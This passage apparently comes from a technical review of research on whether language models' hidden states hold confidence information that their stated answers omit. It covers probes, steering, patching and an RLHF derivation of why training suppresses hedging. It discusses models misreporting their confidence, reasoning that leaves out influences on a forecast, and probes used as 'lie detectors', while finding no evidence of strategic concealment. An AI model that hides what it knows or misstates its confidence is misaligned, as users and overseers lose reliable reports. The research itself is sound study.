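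On two further tasks with free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy instead of answer probabilities. They call these measures "internal", but all of them come from the model's output, so the study does not test whether hidden states contain anything more. It does show that a probe could easily beat stated confidence even if it added nothing to the token probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), recalibrated token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* reports a larger difference for the vision model Qwen2-VL on undegraded images, with 0.92 for token probabilities and 0.49 for stated confidence. In these cases, users who see only the text lose information that can be recovered without access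 to hidden states.

Stronger baselines often remove most of a probe's advantage. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems had an AUROC of 0.76, while a simple predictor fitted to the entropy of the model's output had 0.73. With 135 groups of problems, the difference was well within the margin of error. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.683 and token probabilities with 0.530, but adding simple features of the question to the token probabilities raised their score to 0.681. Some signal did remain in comparisons between two answers to the same question.

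The visible text can predict correctness better than a probe on the hidden states. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small Qwen3 models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for probes on the hidden states. The text features did better because the models usually failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the output.

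### Calibration without better ranking

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developers trained to forecast news events. A typical question is which court will hold a hearing. The prompt usually contains news articles and instructions to give an answer and the probability that it is correct. It also contains an explanation that a Brier score will determine the reward. A forecaster maximizes its expected reward under this rule by stating its actual chance of being right.

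The researchers trained probes on forecasts with known outcomes. The probe they chose was more flexible than a linear probe and used how pairs of features varied together. It read the hidden states at layer 21 across the prompt and most of the model's reasoning. They tested it on 3,020 forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions, and on questions from two news sources outside the training data.

| Test | Probe | Stated probability |
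|---|---|---|
| ECE, main test | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| AUROC, main test | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| ECE, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| ECE, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

In the main test, stated probabilities below 0.5 were close to calibrated, but forecasts stated at 0.93 were correct only 70% of the time and those stated at 0.75 only 44% of the time. The probe halved the calibration error but did not rank the forecasts better. Someone with a record of past forecasts could remove much of the error without looking inside the model, by replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44.

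A conversion of this kind may not work on new topics. The probe remained better calibrated on both outside sources, though its ECE more than tripled on Al Jazeera questions. The AUROC of stated probability fell to 0.587 on those questions, and converting the numbers can't improve a poor ranking.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The main test supports a narrower claim, that the stated numbers rank forecasts as well as the probe does but are too high at the upper end. How much self-knowledge is involved is also unclear. Probes that read the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. At that point the probe can only be detecting something about the question and the articles, possibly whether the articles contain the answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they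 did and about 30% when they did not.

The evidence for a difference in ranking is better in two models that the researchers did not train for forecasting. The probe had an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691 for stated probability in GLM-4.5-Air, and 0.768 against 0.669 in GLM-4.7-Flash. The models sometimes wrote a draft answer or probability in their reasoning, where the probe could read it. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's lead was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero.

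Xi and colleagues also found that both calibration and ranking improved. Their probe, trained only on trivia, stayed calibrated on another set of factual questions, where the ECE of stated confidence more than doubled. On maths problems, its ranking carried over but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

The maths test in the forecasting study used a stronger baseline, the best confidence score the researchers could get from the output. On 580 answers to competition problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.894 for the original Qwen3-8B, against 0.752 for token probabilities. For a version trained with rewards for calibrated statements of confidence, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865. That version's stated confidence, after recalibration, had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). These results suggest that hidden states contain more information than the token probabilities, although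 the baselines did not include a classifier that reads the problem and the written solution.

Sarfati and colleagues also describe their probes as lie detectors. They removed one news article at a time from the forecaster's prompt and compared the new forecast with the old one. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these the written reasoning changed no more than it usually does between samples. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107. In these cases the reasoning left out an influence on the forecast, but comparing the two stated probabilities was enough to show the change. When the researchers added a fabricated article instead, the model adopted its claims and cited it in 81% of questions, and adopted them without mentioning it in 2.5%.

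### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

An experiment by Goel and colleagues with planted arithmetic errors shows that a probe can far outperform the model's output on one task and be useless for a related one. Their dataset had 500 problems of two to four steps, with planted errors such as an answer that was off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

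Probes detected the corrupted chains with AUROCs above 0.98, while the best score based on token probabilities reached 0.69. Probes trained on four kinds of error and tested on the fifth still had AUROCs above 0.91. But without extended reasoning, the models never hedged, and when asked to rate their confidence, they nearly always gave one of two values, with similar error rates at both.

But at the layer where each probe was best at detecting corruption, its AUROC for predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance. The probe's score is much the same whether the model recovers from a wrong intermediate result or is misled by it.

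Goel and colleagues caution that their result establishes "decodability, not causation", since the model may not use the information the probe detects. In one experiment, they had the model redo the suspect step and continue from the new result. The share of corrupted chains that the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve correspondingly, so what the probe detected may not have been the cause of the wrong answers.

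The finding that wrong answers could not be predicted rests on limited evidence. The models solved at most 31% of the problems even without a planted error, so in most chains the error could not have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Anyone who checked the arithmetic could also have found the planted errors in the text.

### Two noisy estimators

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Cognitive Dissonance* that such gaps can arise without concealment, because a probe and a model's output are two imperfect estimators of the same fact. They will sometimes disagree, and either may be right.

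One study compared linear probes with output probabilities for two older base models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%. If their errors were independent, only the probe would be right on about 14% of the questions, and only the output on about 10%. Real errors overlap, so the actual shares would be lower. But anyone who looked only at the questions where the probe was right and the output wrong would find many apparent cases of a model "knowing" the answer and giving another.

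Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the probe and the output by how confident each was. In **confabulation**, the output is confidently wrong and the probe has low confidence. In **heterogeneity**, the probe and the output do well on different questions. In **"deception"**, which they put in quotation marks, the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong, though they note that even this would not establish an intention to deceive. Only CREAK, a set of true and false claims, produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset. Elsewhere, the probe's advantage came largely from better calibration on uncertain answers.

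A weighted average of the probe and the output was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six tests, and reached 90.5% for GPT-J on SciQ. If the probe had simply recovered information missing from the output, adding the output should not have improved accuracy.

The output's accuracy on CREAK was 50% to 51%, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Villuri and colleagues found a clear case of this in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They asked it whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, followed from the premises. It answered "yes" every time, but a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

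Most of that information was also in the output. Before choosing a word, a model gives every token a raw score, and here it answers "yes" whenever

margin = score("yes") − score("no")

is above zero. The margin was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, but it was usually larger for the valid ones, with an AUROC of 0.89. By moving the threshold from zero to a fitted value, Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the margin reached an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989, which leaves little for hidden states to add. The base version of the smallest model had the same bias towards "yes", so preference training did not create it.

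*Inside-Out* answers part of this case. Neither better calibration nor a misplaced threshold can explain its result, because K depends only on the order of the answers. Gekhman and colleagues calculated P(True) from the scores for two options, "correct" and "incorrect", so it ranks answers exactly as a margin between those options would. The probe still ranked answers better. For obscure facts, then, hidden states can hold information that these output scores miss, while in the logic task nearly all the information in the hidden states reached the output. The main forecasting test is closer to what Liu and colleagues described, with equal ranking and better calibration.

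None of the newer results is evidence of deception. *Inside-Out* prompted Llama and Mistral to try their best to find the correct answer, and nothing in the task rewarded leaving it out. The forecaster overstated its confidence even though its scoring rule penalised overconfidence.

### What the labelled answers add

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, whereas the external scores required no training. The probe may therefore have learned information from the labels that the model lacked.

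The facts about the people in the test questions must have come from the model, not the labels. The researchers removed overlaps between the training and test questions, and about 4,000 weights fitted to other questions can't store who is married to whom in the test set. The labels served to identify the direction in the hidden states that goes with correct answers. This took relatively little data, since half as many questions worked nearly as well.

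A fairer comparison trains the output as well as the probe. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs, its output beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and lost by 1.7 on the third dataset. This shows that training accounts for some of the advantage probes have over untrained output scores. It doesn't prove that the original output contained the same information, because fine-tuning changes the model and may teach it new facts. *Inside-Out* includes no external score trained on the same 2,000 questions, and some of its 40% gap could disappear if it did.

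A probe trained on correctness labels may instead learn to detect the model's own judgement of an answer, because that judgement usually agrees with the facts. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by examining wrong answers that a model endorsed and right answers that it rejected. Directions derived from correctness labels often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. In four instruct models with up to 14 billion parameters, the direction associated with self-judgement transferred between maths and factual recall, while the one associated with correctness did not. Researchers can also ask a model for its judgement, as P(True) does, so this part of the signal is not necessarily hidden.

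A separate classifier trained on labelled examples can extract information from a model's hidden states that is missing from the model's ordinary answers, but this doesn't establish that the model could have used that information. Concealment would require the information to be available to the process that writes the answer. Testing this requires interventions on the hidden states, such as steering, as well as better probes.

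## How a model turns internal uncertainty into words

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer, or answer and state how confident it is. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, although both are ways of expressing uncertainty (*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, 2026). Interventions on hidden states suggest that declining and stated confidence have partly different causes.

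### Declining to answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked inside the company's model Claude for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Claude by default treats the subject of a question as unfamiliar and declines to answer. Features for known entities inhibit this default, so when the name "Michael Jordan" activates them, the model answers.

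These features respond to the name rather than to the fact the user wants. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is well known enough for his name to activate them, so they may switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the information requested. The model then states a guess in the same way it states an answer it knows. This kind of hallucination involves no concealment, because the familiarity of a name is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer a question about that person.

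Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ aⱼdⱼ + b

Here dⱼ is a direction in the dictionary, aⱼ is how active it is, and b is a constant. For any token, most of the aⱼ are zero, so it is practical to look up when a direction becomes active.

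The researchers asked the base models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They then searched for directions that were active on names in one group but not the other. The best ones were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. One direction for unknown entities was active on the nonexistent player "Wilson Brown", the film title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

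Although these directions came from the base model, they also controlled refusals in the instruct version, which Google had trained to decline when it lacks an answer. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly and, in one example, led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown.

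The steering was strong, because the added directions were about twice as long as the hidden states. In a test that avoids this problem, Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence that the model uses the direction in ordinary operation. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

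The base model could already tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and training it as an assistant seems to have connected that ability to a new behaviour, refusing. This suggests that later training can do more than suppress uncertainty.

The unknown-entity direction helps to block factual recall as well as to trigger a refusal. Some attention heads, the units that make up the attention mechanism in each layer, normally copy facts about an entity from its name to the end of the question. In Gemma 2, these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names.

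Steering had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. The researchers asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", and asked the same about other entities. The model leaned towards "yes" even for entities it didn't know. Steering changed the margin between "yes" and "no" in the expected direction, but only slightly.

A separate search found a direction that predicted errors among the questions the instruct model did not refuse, with an AUROC of 0.73 just before the answer began. In ordinary text, the same direction is active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The model's activations therefore carried some signal that its answer might be wrong, and it answered anyway. As with other predictions made before the answer, part of this signal may reflect how obscure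 the question is.

### Where a confidence rating comes from

Kumaran and colleagues studied how a model produces a confidence rating by showing Gemma 3 27B trivia questions along with its own earlier answers. A line break followed each answer, then instructions to choose a confidence class such as "almost certain", and then a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The ratings were fairly good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

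The model might work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, by looking back from the colon at the question and answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this just-in-time computation. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve the result later, which they call cached retrieval. The line break is a good place to tell these apart because it comes before the request for a rating, and a hidden state can only contain information from its own token and earlier ones.

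Steering gave the first evidence for cached retrieval. The confidence directions described earlier had their largest effect at the line break in layers 21 to 25 and at the colon in layers 30 to 35. They had no effect at the token after the line break or the one just before the answer. If the model computed confidence only at the colon, steering at the line break should have had no effect. The researchers also checked that the answers contained no words such as "maybe" or "probably", so the directions did not simply capture hedging in the answers.

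Steering is an artificial intervention, and a model may respond to a direction that it doesn't normally use. **Patching** avoids this by putting back a hidden state that the model itself produced. The researchers took answers that Gemma had rated highly and replaced the input for every answer token with an average, so the model could no longer tell what the answer was. Its confidence fell to the lowest class. They then copied a single hidden state from the original run into the altered one. Copying the state at the line break restored part of the confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Copying the state at the colon restored nearly all of it, but only after layer 30, and copying the state at the token after the line break restored none. The hidden state at the line break therefore contains enough information to raise the rating even when the model can't read the answer. Replacing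 that hidden state with an average partly disrupted the rating.

Patching leaves open the possibility that the line break might store only the content of the answer, from which later layers compute confidence. The swap test addresses this by moving the hidden state at the line break from one question to another. If that state held only the content of an answer, the swap would disrupt the rating without consistently raising or lowering it. Instead, moving the hidden state from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with the same confidence had only a general disruptive effect.

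The researchers traced how confidence information moves by blocking attention between tokens. When they stopped the colon from attending to the question and answer, the first token of the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. This rules out a fresh evaluation at the colon. Blocking the colon from the line break also did little at first, but the information could have travelled through the more than one hundred tokens between them. Blocking this connection changed 21% of ratings in a much shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. Confidence therefore moves from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

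Even with the shorter prompt, where each block covered 12 layers, most ratings did not change, so Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant route but not the only one. They found that the line break played a similar role in Qwen2.5 7B and on maths and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping gave similar results, but replacing the hidden state at the line break with an average had little effect. The model's written reasoning also contained information about confidence, which it could also have used to produce the rating.

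The stored evaluation is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Steering and patching at the token that produces the answer had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues compare these findings to a neuroscience theory in which a separate process evaluates a decision after the brain has made it, and they call the ratings "automatic, sophisticated self-evaluation".

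An evaluation can be separate from the token probabilities without being more accurate. The average token probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 of stated confidence, so whatever else goes into the rating did not, on balance, help to identify errors. Probes could also predict correctness from the hidden states at tokens where steering had no effect, including the one after the line break, so some information about errors in the hidden states may never reach the rating.

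### Directions for accuracy and for stated confidence

Miranda Miao and Lyle Ungar argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that overconfidence comes entirely from how models turn internal uncertainty into words. They call it "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". They prompted the model in three ways, asking it to solve a problem, to rate its chance of success without attempting the problem, or to do both in a joint prompt. They took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

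For each problem, they measured accuracy as the share of 50 sampled solutions that were correct, and fitted a linear probe to predict it. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output correlated with this share at 0.80. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The weights of the two probes are the almost unrelated directions mentioned earlier, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

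This does not prove that stated confidence ignores accuracy. Two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ can give correlated outputs even if their weights are orthogonal, because the numbers in a hidden state vary together:

correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how each pair of numbers varies together. Suppose one probe reads only the first number in the hidden state and the other reads only the second. The cosine between their weights is 0. If the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6 across questions, however, so do the probes' outputs.

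To check for hidden overlap of this sort, Miao and Ungar found ten directions in the hidden states that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence. Removing the accuracy directions hardly affected predictions of stated confidence, which kept 96% to 99% of their explanatory power. Removing the confidence directions weakened predictions of accuracy more, leaving 72% to 96%. The highest correlation between combinations of directions from the two sets was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers and reached 0.40 at most. Accuracy and stated confidence are therefore weakly linked, which is consistent with confidence ratings that rank answers somewhat better than chance.

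They also computed directions more simply, by subtracting the average hidden state for low confidence from the average for high confidence, and likewise for accuracy. The cosine similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its chances. With the joint prompt it fell as low as −0.63, meaning the two directions were largely opposed. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem registers as confidence.

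However, reasoning can't be the direct cause, because the model is told to give the rating before the solution in the joint prompt, and the hidden states come from the end of that prompt, before the model has begun to reason. The request to do both tasks must be enough to change the relation. The figures also depend on the method. For the same model, the cosine is below 0.04 between probe weights and +0.26 between differences of averages. A probe's weights discount patterns that vary for other reasons, such as the topic of the question, while a difference of averages includes them.

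Steering experiments show that a direction in the model's hidden states causally affects the confidence it states. To find this direction, the researchers added notes to the prompt asking for a confidence rating, ranging from a warning that the model was probably wrong to advice to trust its reasoning. They then compared the hidden states when the model gave high and low ratings for the same question. Adding the direction in Llama 3.1 8B raised its average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% to 86%, while subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. A direction derived from maths problems also changed ratings on trivia.

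Directions from the base models worked on the instruct models too:

| Instruct model | Average confidence, steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

Miao and Ungar take this as a sign that instruct models are overconfident because of a readout failure, not because they have lost the underlying signal. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the direction controlling stated confidence survives later training. Because that direction was derived from high and low ratings rather than from accuracy, the experiment does not show whether the accuracy signal also survives.

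They also supplied the missing connection by using a probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question, then choosing a steering strength that would bring its stated confidence to that level. On maths problems, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. A model's ratings can therefore express its accuracy when something else, here a probe trained on graded answers, supplies the right value.

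### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that push its confidence ratings too high. Besides attention heads, each layer has an MLP block, which processes each token's hidden state separately. The researchers asked Qwen2.5 3B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation with the correct answer in its place.

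One might expect the correct answer to raise the model's confidence, but in some cases it sharply lowered it. Zhao and colleagues concentrated on these cases, in which the model was much more confident in its own mistake than in the truth. To measure its leaning before it wrote a rating, they used the raw scores it gives to possible ratings:

margin = average score of high ratings (70 to 99) − average score of low ratings (0 to 30)

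They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the margin. In Qwen, nearly all of the most important components were MLP blocks in the last third of the network. In Llama, they were two attention heads and MLP blocks in the middle and later layers. Eight of Qwen's top ten components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the other two sets. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the margin.

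The researchers tried two repairs on the top ten components. Ablation replaces each component's output at the last token before the rating with a fixed average. Steering subtracts a fixed direction, multiplied by a chosen strength. Both make the same change for every question, so neither takes account of whether a particular answer is likely to be right. These are the results for Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities:

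| Repair | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Ablation reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.018, almost entirely by lowering the confidence ratings. The Brier score fell by 0.334. Its reliability term can't be smaller than the square of the ECE, so before ablation that term was at least 0.570², or 0.325. If it fell nearly to zero, as the new ECE suggests, only about 0.01 of the improvement can have come from better separating right answers from wrong ones.

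The ablated ratings are also about as good as a constant forecast, which would have a Brier score of 0.16 if Llama gets 20% of these questions right. Strong steering levels off at almost the same score, as expected if the ratings were collapsing towards a single value. Steering at a strength of 0.5 gives a better Brier score, 0.146, so those ratings still distinguish right from wrong answers to some extent. The original ratings may have distinguished them equally well. Comparing AUROC before and after the repair would settle this, but Zhao and colleagues report only ECE and Brier scores.

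Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, are weaker still. A model that states 50% for every answer gets a Brier score of 0.25, whatever its accuracy. Qwen's best score after steering was 0.263, which is worse. Ablation slightly worsened Llama's score, from 0.265 to 0.269, though steering lowered it to 0.242.

Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve from stated confidence to accuracy on graded answers, had a lower ECE than the best steering in all four comparisons. It normally leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged and doesn't change the model's internals. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat such methods. They present the repair mainly as evidence that these components cause high ratings, and it supports that conclusion.

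The evidence that the components are insensitive to correctness comes from a limited set of cases. The researchers report that the circuit responds to whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. But they found the circuit using only cases where the correct answer lowered confidence. When they traced the cases where it raised confidence, they found a different set of components, mostly attention heads, and the top ten components in each set did not overlap. So even these small models have components through which a correct answer can raise the confidence rating.

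A repair can also convey information about individual answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, had Qwen3 4B solve maths problems and then state whether it was confident, yes or no. It chose "yes" 97.5% of the time. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states in the fixed text between the answer and the rating, to tell wrong answers marked "yes" from right ones. If the probe's estimate p that the answer was wrong reached 0.5, they rescaled the output of each attention head in the next four layers:

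new output = (1 + (g − 1)p) × old output

where g is a number learned separately for each head. If p was below 0.5, they changed nothing.

This changed 82% of the wrong "yes" ratings to "no", along with 11% of the right ones. The AUROC of the probability of "yes" rose from 0.67 to 0.90, and ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.117. For Gemma 3 4B, AUROC rose only from 0.77 to 0.82. Steering every response in the same direction at the same layer changed almost nothing in either model.

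The improvement in Qwen is the most direct evidence here for readout failure. By the middle layers, the hidden states already contained information that could have made the rating far more accurate, but the unmodified model made little use of it. That information may not be specific to the answer or to the model. A probe that only recognised hard problems would also improve the ranking, and much of what probes detect in maths is question difficulty.

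### Self-evaluation and accuracy

These findings seem to conflict. Kumaran and colleagues describe ratings as genuine self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar find them largely unrelated to accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trace them to components that respond little to correctness. The researchers used different models, had them rate different things, and judged the results in different ways.

| Study | Models | What the model rates | Relation to correctness, without repairs |
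|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | A trivia answer already written | AUROC 0.71 |
| Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5 7B, base version | Its chance of solving a problem not yet attempted | Cosine below 0.04 between probe weights |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B | A factual answer already written | ECE 0.17 to 0.57 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B | A maths answer already written | AUROC 0.67 and 0.77 |

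Model size explains some of the difference but not all of it. In Cacioli's trivia tests, Gemma 3 4B's ratings were little better than chance, while those of the 27-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.71. Larger models can also do badly. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a later study by Dharshan Kumaran alone, tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B on difficult multiple-choice questions. Ratings on a scale of labelled classes had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.65, while token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80.

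The difficulty of the questions may matter more than the size of the model. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) compared six combinations of model and benchmark and found that stated confidence tended to separate right answers from wrong ones better where the model was more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.71, but with only six cases this could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

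The two studies also differ in timing. Miao and Ungar asked for a rating before the model answered, so the rating could only forecast its ability. Kumaran and colleagues traced an evaluation that formed only once the answer was complete. A model could forecast its ability badly and still evaluate a finished answer reasonably well.

The wording of the prompt also affects how a model rates its confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that well-chosen examples can stop a model from giving nearly every answer the same rating. But telling a model to reflect its internal probabilities did not by itself make its ratings follow them.

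The same behaviour can also look informative or useless depending on the measure. For Qwen3 4B, the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.67, but nearly every answer got a "yes", so a user who saw only the word would learn almost nothing. A model with the high ECEs that Zhao and colleagues report could still tend to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

Kumaran's later study suggests that the ratings evaluate something other than correctness. If self-evaluation had to mean estimating correctness, a real conflict would remain. The ratings tracked a model's later choice to commit to its answer or abstain more closely than they tracked correctness, by as much as 0.26 in AUROC, even though the request for a rating had not mentioned the choice. Token probabilities generally predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

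If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, its ratings will predict abstention very well even if they are only noisy estimates of correctness. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's choice, but its relation to correctness dropped almost to chance. These two results would not occur together if the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness.

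The hidden states fit this account. In the two Gemma models, the hidden state just after the answer predicted whether the model would later stand by it, before the model had read the question about doing so. The direction for this decision was nearly orthogonal to the direction for correctness. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how the model chose between answering and abstaining. Kumaran calls the shared state "commit-readiness", a disposition to stand behind an answer. The pattern in the ratings also appeared in four reasoning models.

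Abstaining and stating low confidence therefore seem to share a cause when the model judges an answer it has already given. Known-entity features control a different kind of refusal, which depends on whether the model recognises a name before it answers.

On this account, ratings can come from real self-evaluation and still be poor guides to accuracy. The ratings do express the result of the evaluation, but the evaluation uses only part of the information about correctness in the hidden states and mixes it with the model's readiness to commit to an answer, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. This differs from the simplest kind of readout failure, in which the model has a good internal estimate of accuracy that never reaches the output. None of these experiments gave the models an incentive to rate their answers highly, so they provide no evidence of strategic concealment.

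## Why training rewards sounding sure

Unlike those experiments, training often rewards confident wording. A short derivation shows that even a small reward for it can greatly change a model's output without changing the information the model encodes.

### How a small penalty on hedging changes the output

Left unchecked, RLHF can push a model into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x, the training algorithm tries to maximise

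Σ π(y|x) × [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where the sum runs over possible responses y. π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability of writing y, π(y|x) is the probability after training, r(x,y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. The expression in square brackets must then have the same value for every response. Solving for π gives the standard result, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, also use:

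π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The sign ∝ means the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

Now suppose the model can word an answer directly ("It's Glasgow") or with a hedge ("I'm not sure, but I think it's Glasgow"), and the hedged version always scores d points lower. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the rescaling and leaves

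π*(hedged) / π*(direct) = [ π_ref(hedged) / π_ref(direct) ] × exp(−d/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of hedging by the same factor on every question. With d = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is exp(−2), or about 0.135.

| | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging before training | 40% | 80% |
| Odds of hedging before | 0.67 | 4 |
| Odds of hedging after | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Hedging after training | 8% | 35% |

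The model still hedges more on the harder question, so an AUROC calculated from its probability of hedging would not change. But if the starting model hedged exactly as often as it was wrong, the trained model hedges far too rarely. The penalty d does not depend on whether the answer is right, and hedging can fall without the model losing any knowledge. This is the simplest form of learned suppression. The formula describes only the output, though, so it can't establish that a real model's internal signal survives training.

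A user who sees one response can tell whether the model hedged, but not how likely it was to hedge. Suppose half of all questions are like the easier one and half are like the harder one. Training raises the share of direct answers that are to harder questions from 25% to 41%, so a direct answer is less reassuring than before. A hedge becomes a better warning sign, because the share of hedged answers that are to harder questions rises from 67% to 81%, but hedged answers fall from 60% of all answers to 22%.

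In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, mainly because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Penalizing hedging during training would produce low rates like these, but so would starting with a model that seldom hedged.

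### What the derivation assumes

The size of d means nothing by itself. As Lamparth and colleagues note, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so only the ratio d/β matters. The usual way of training a reward model does connect d to people's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is

σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) )

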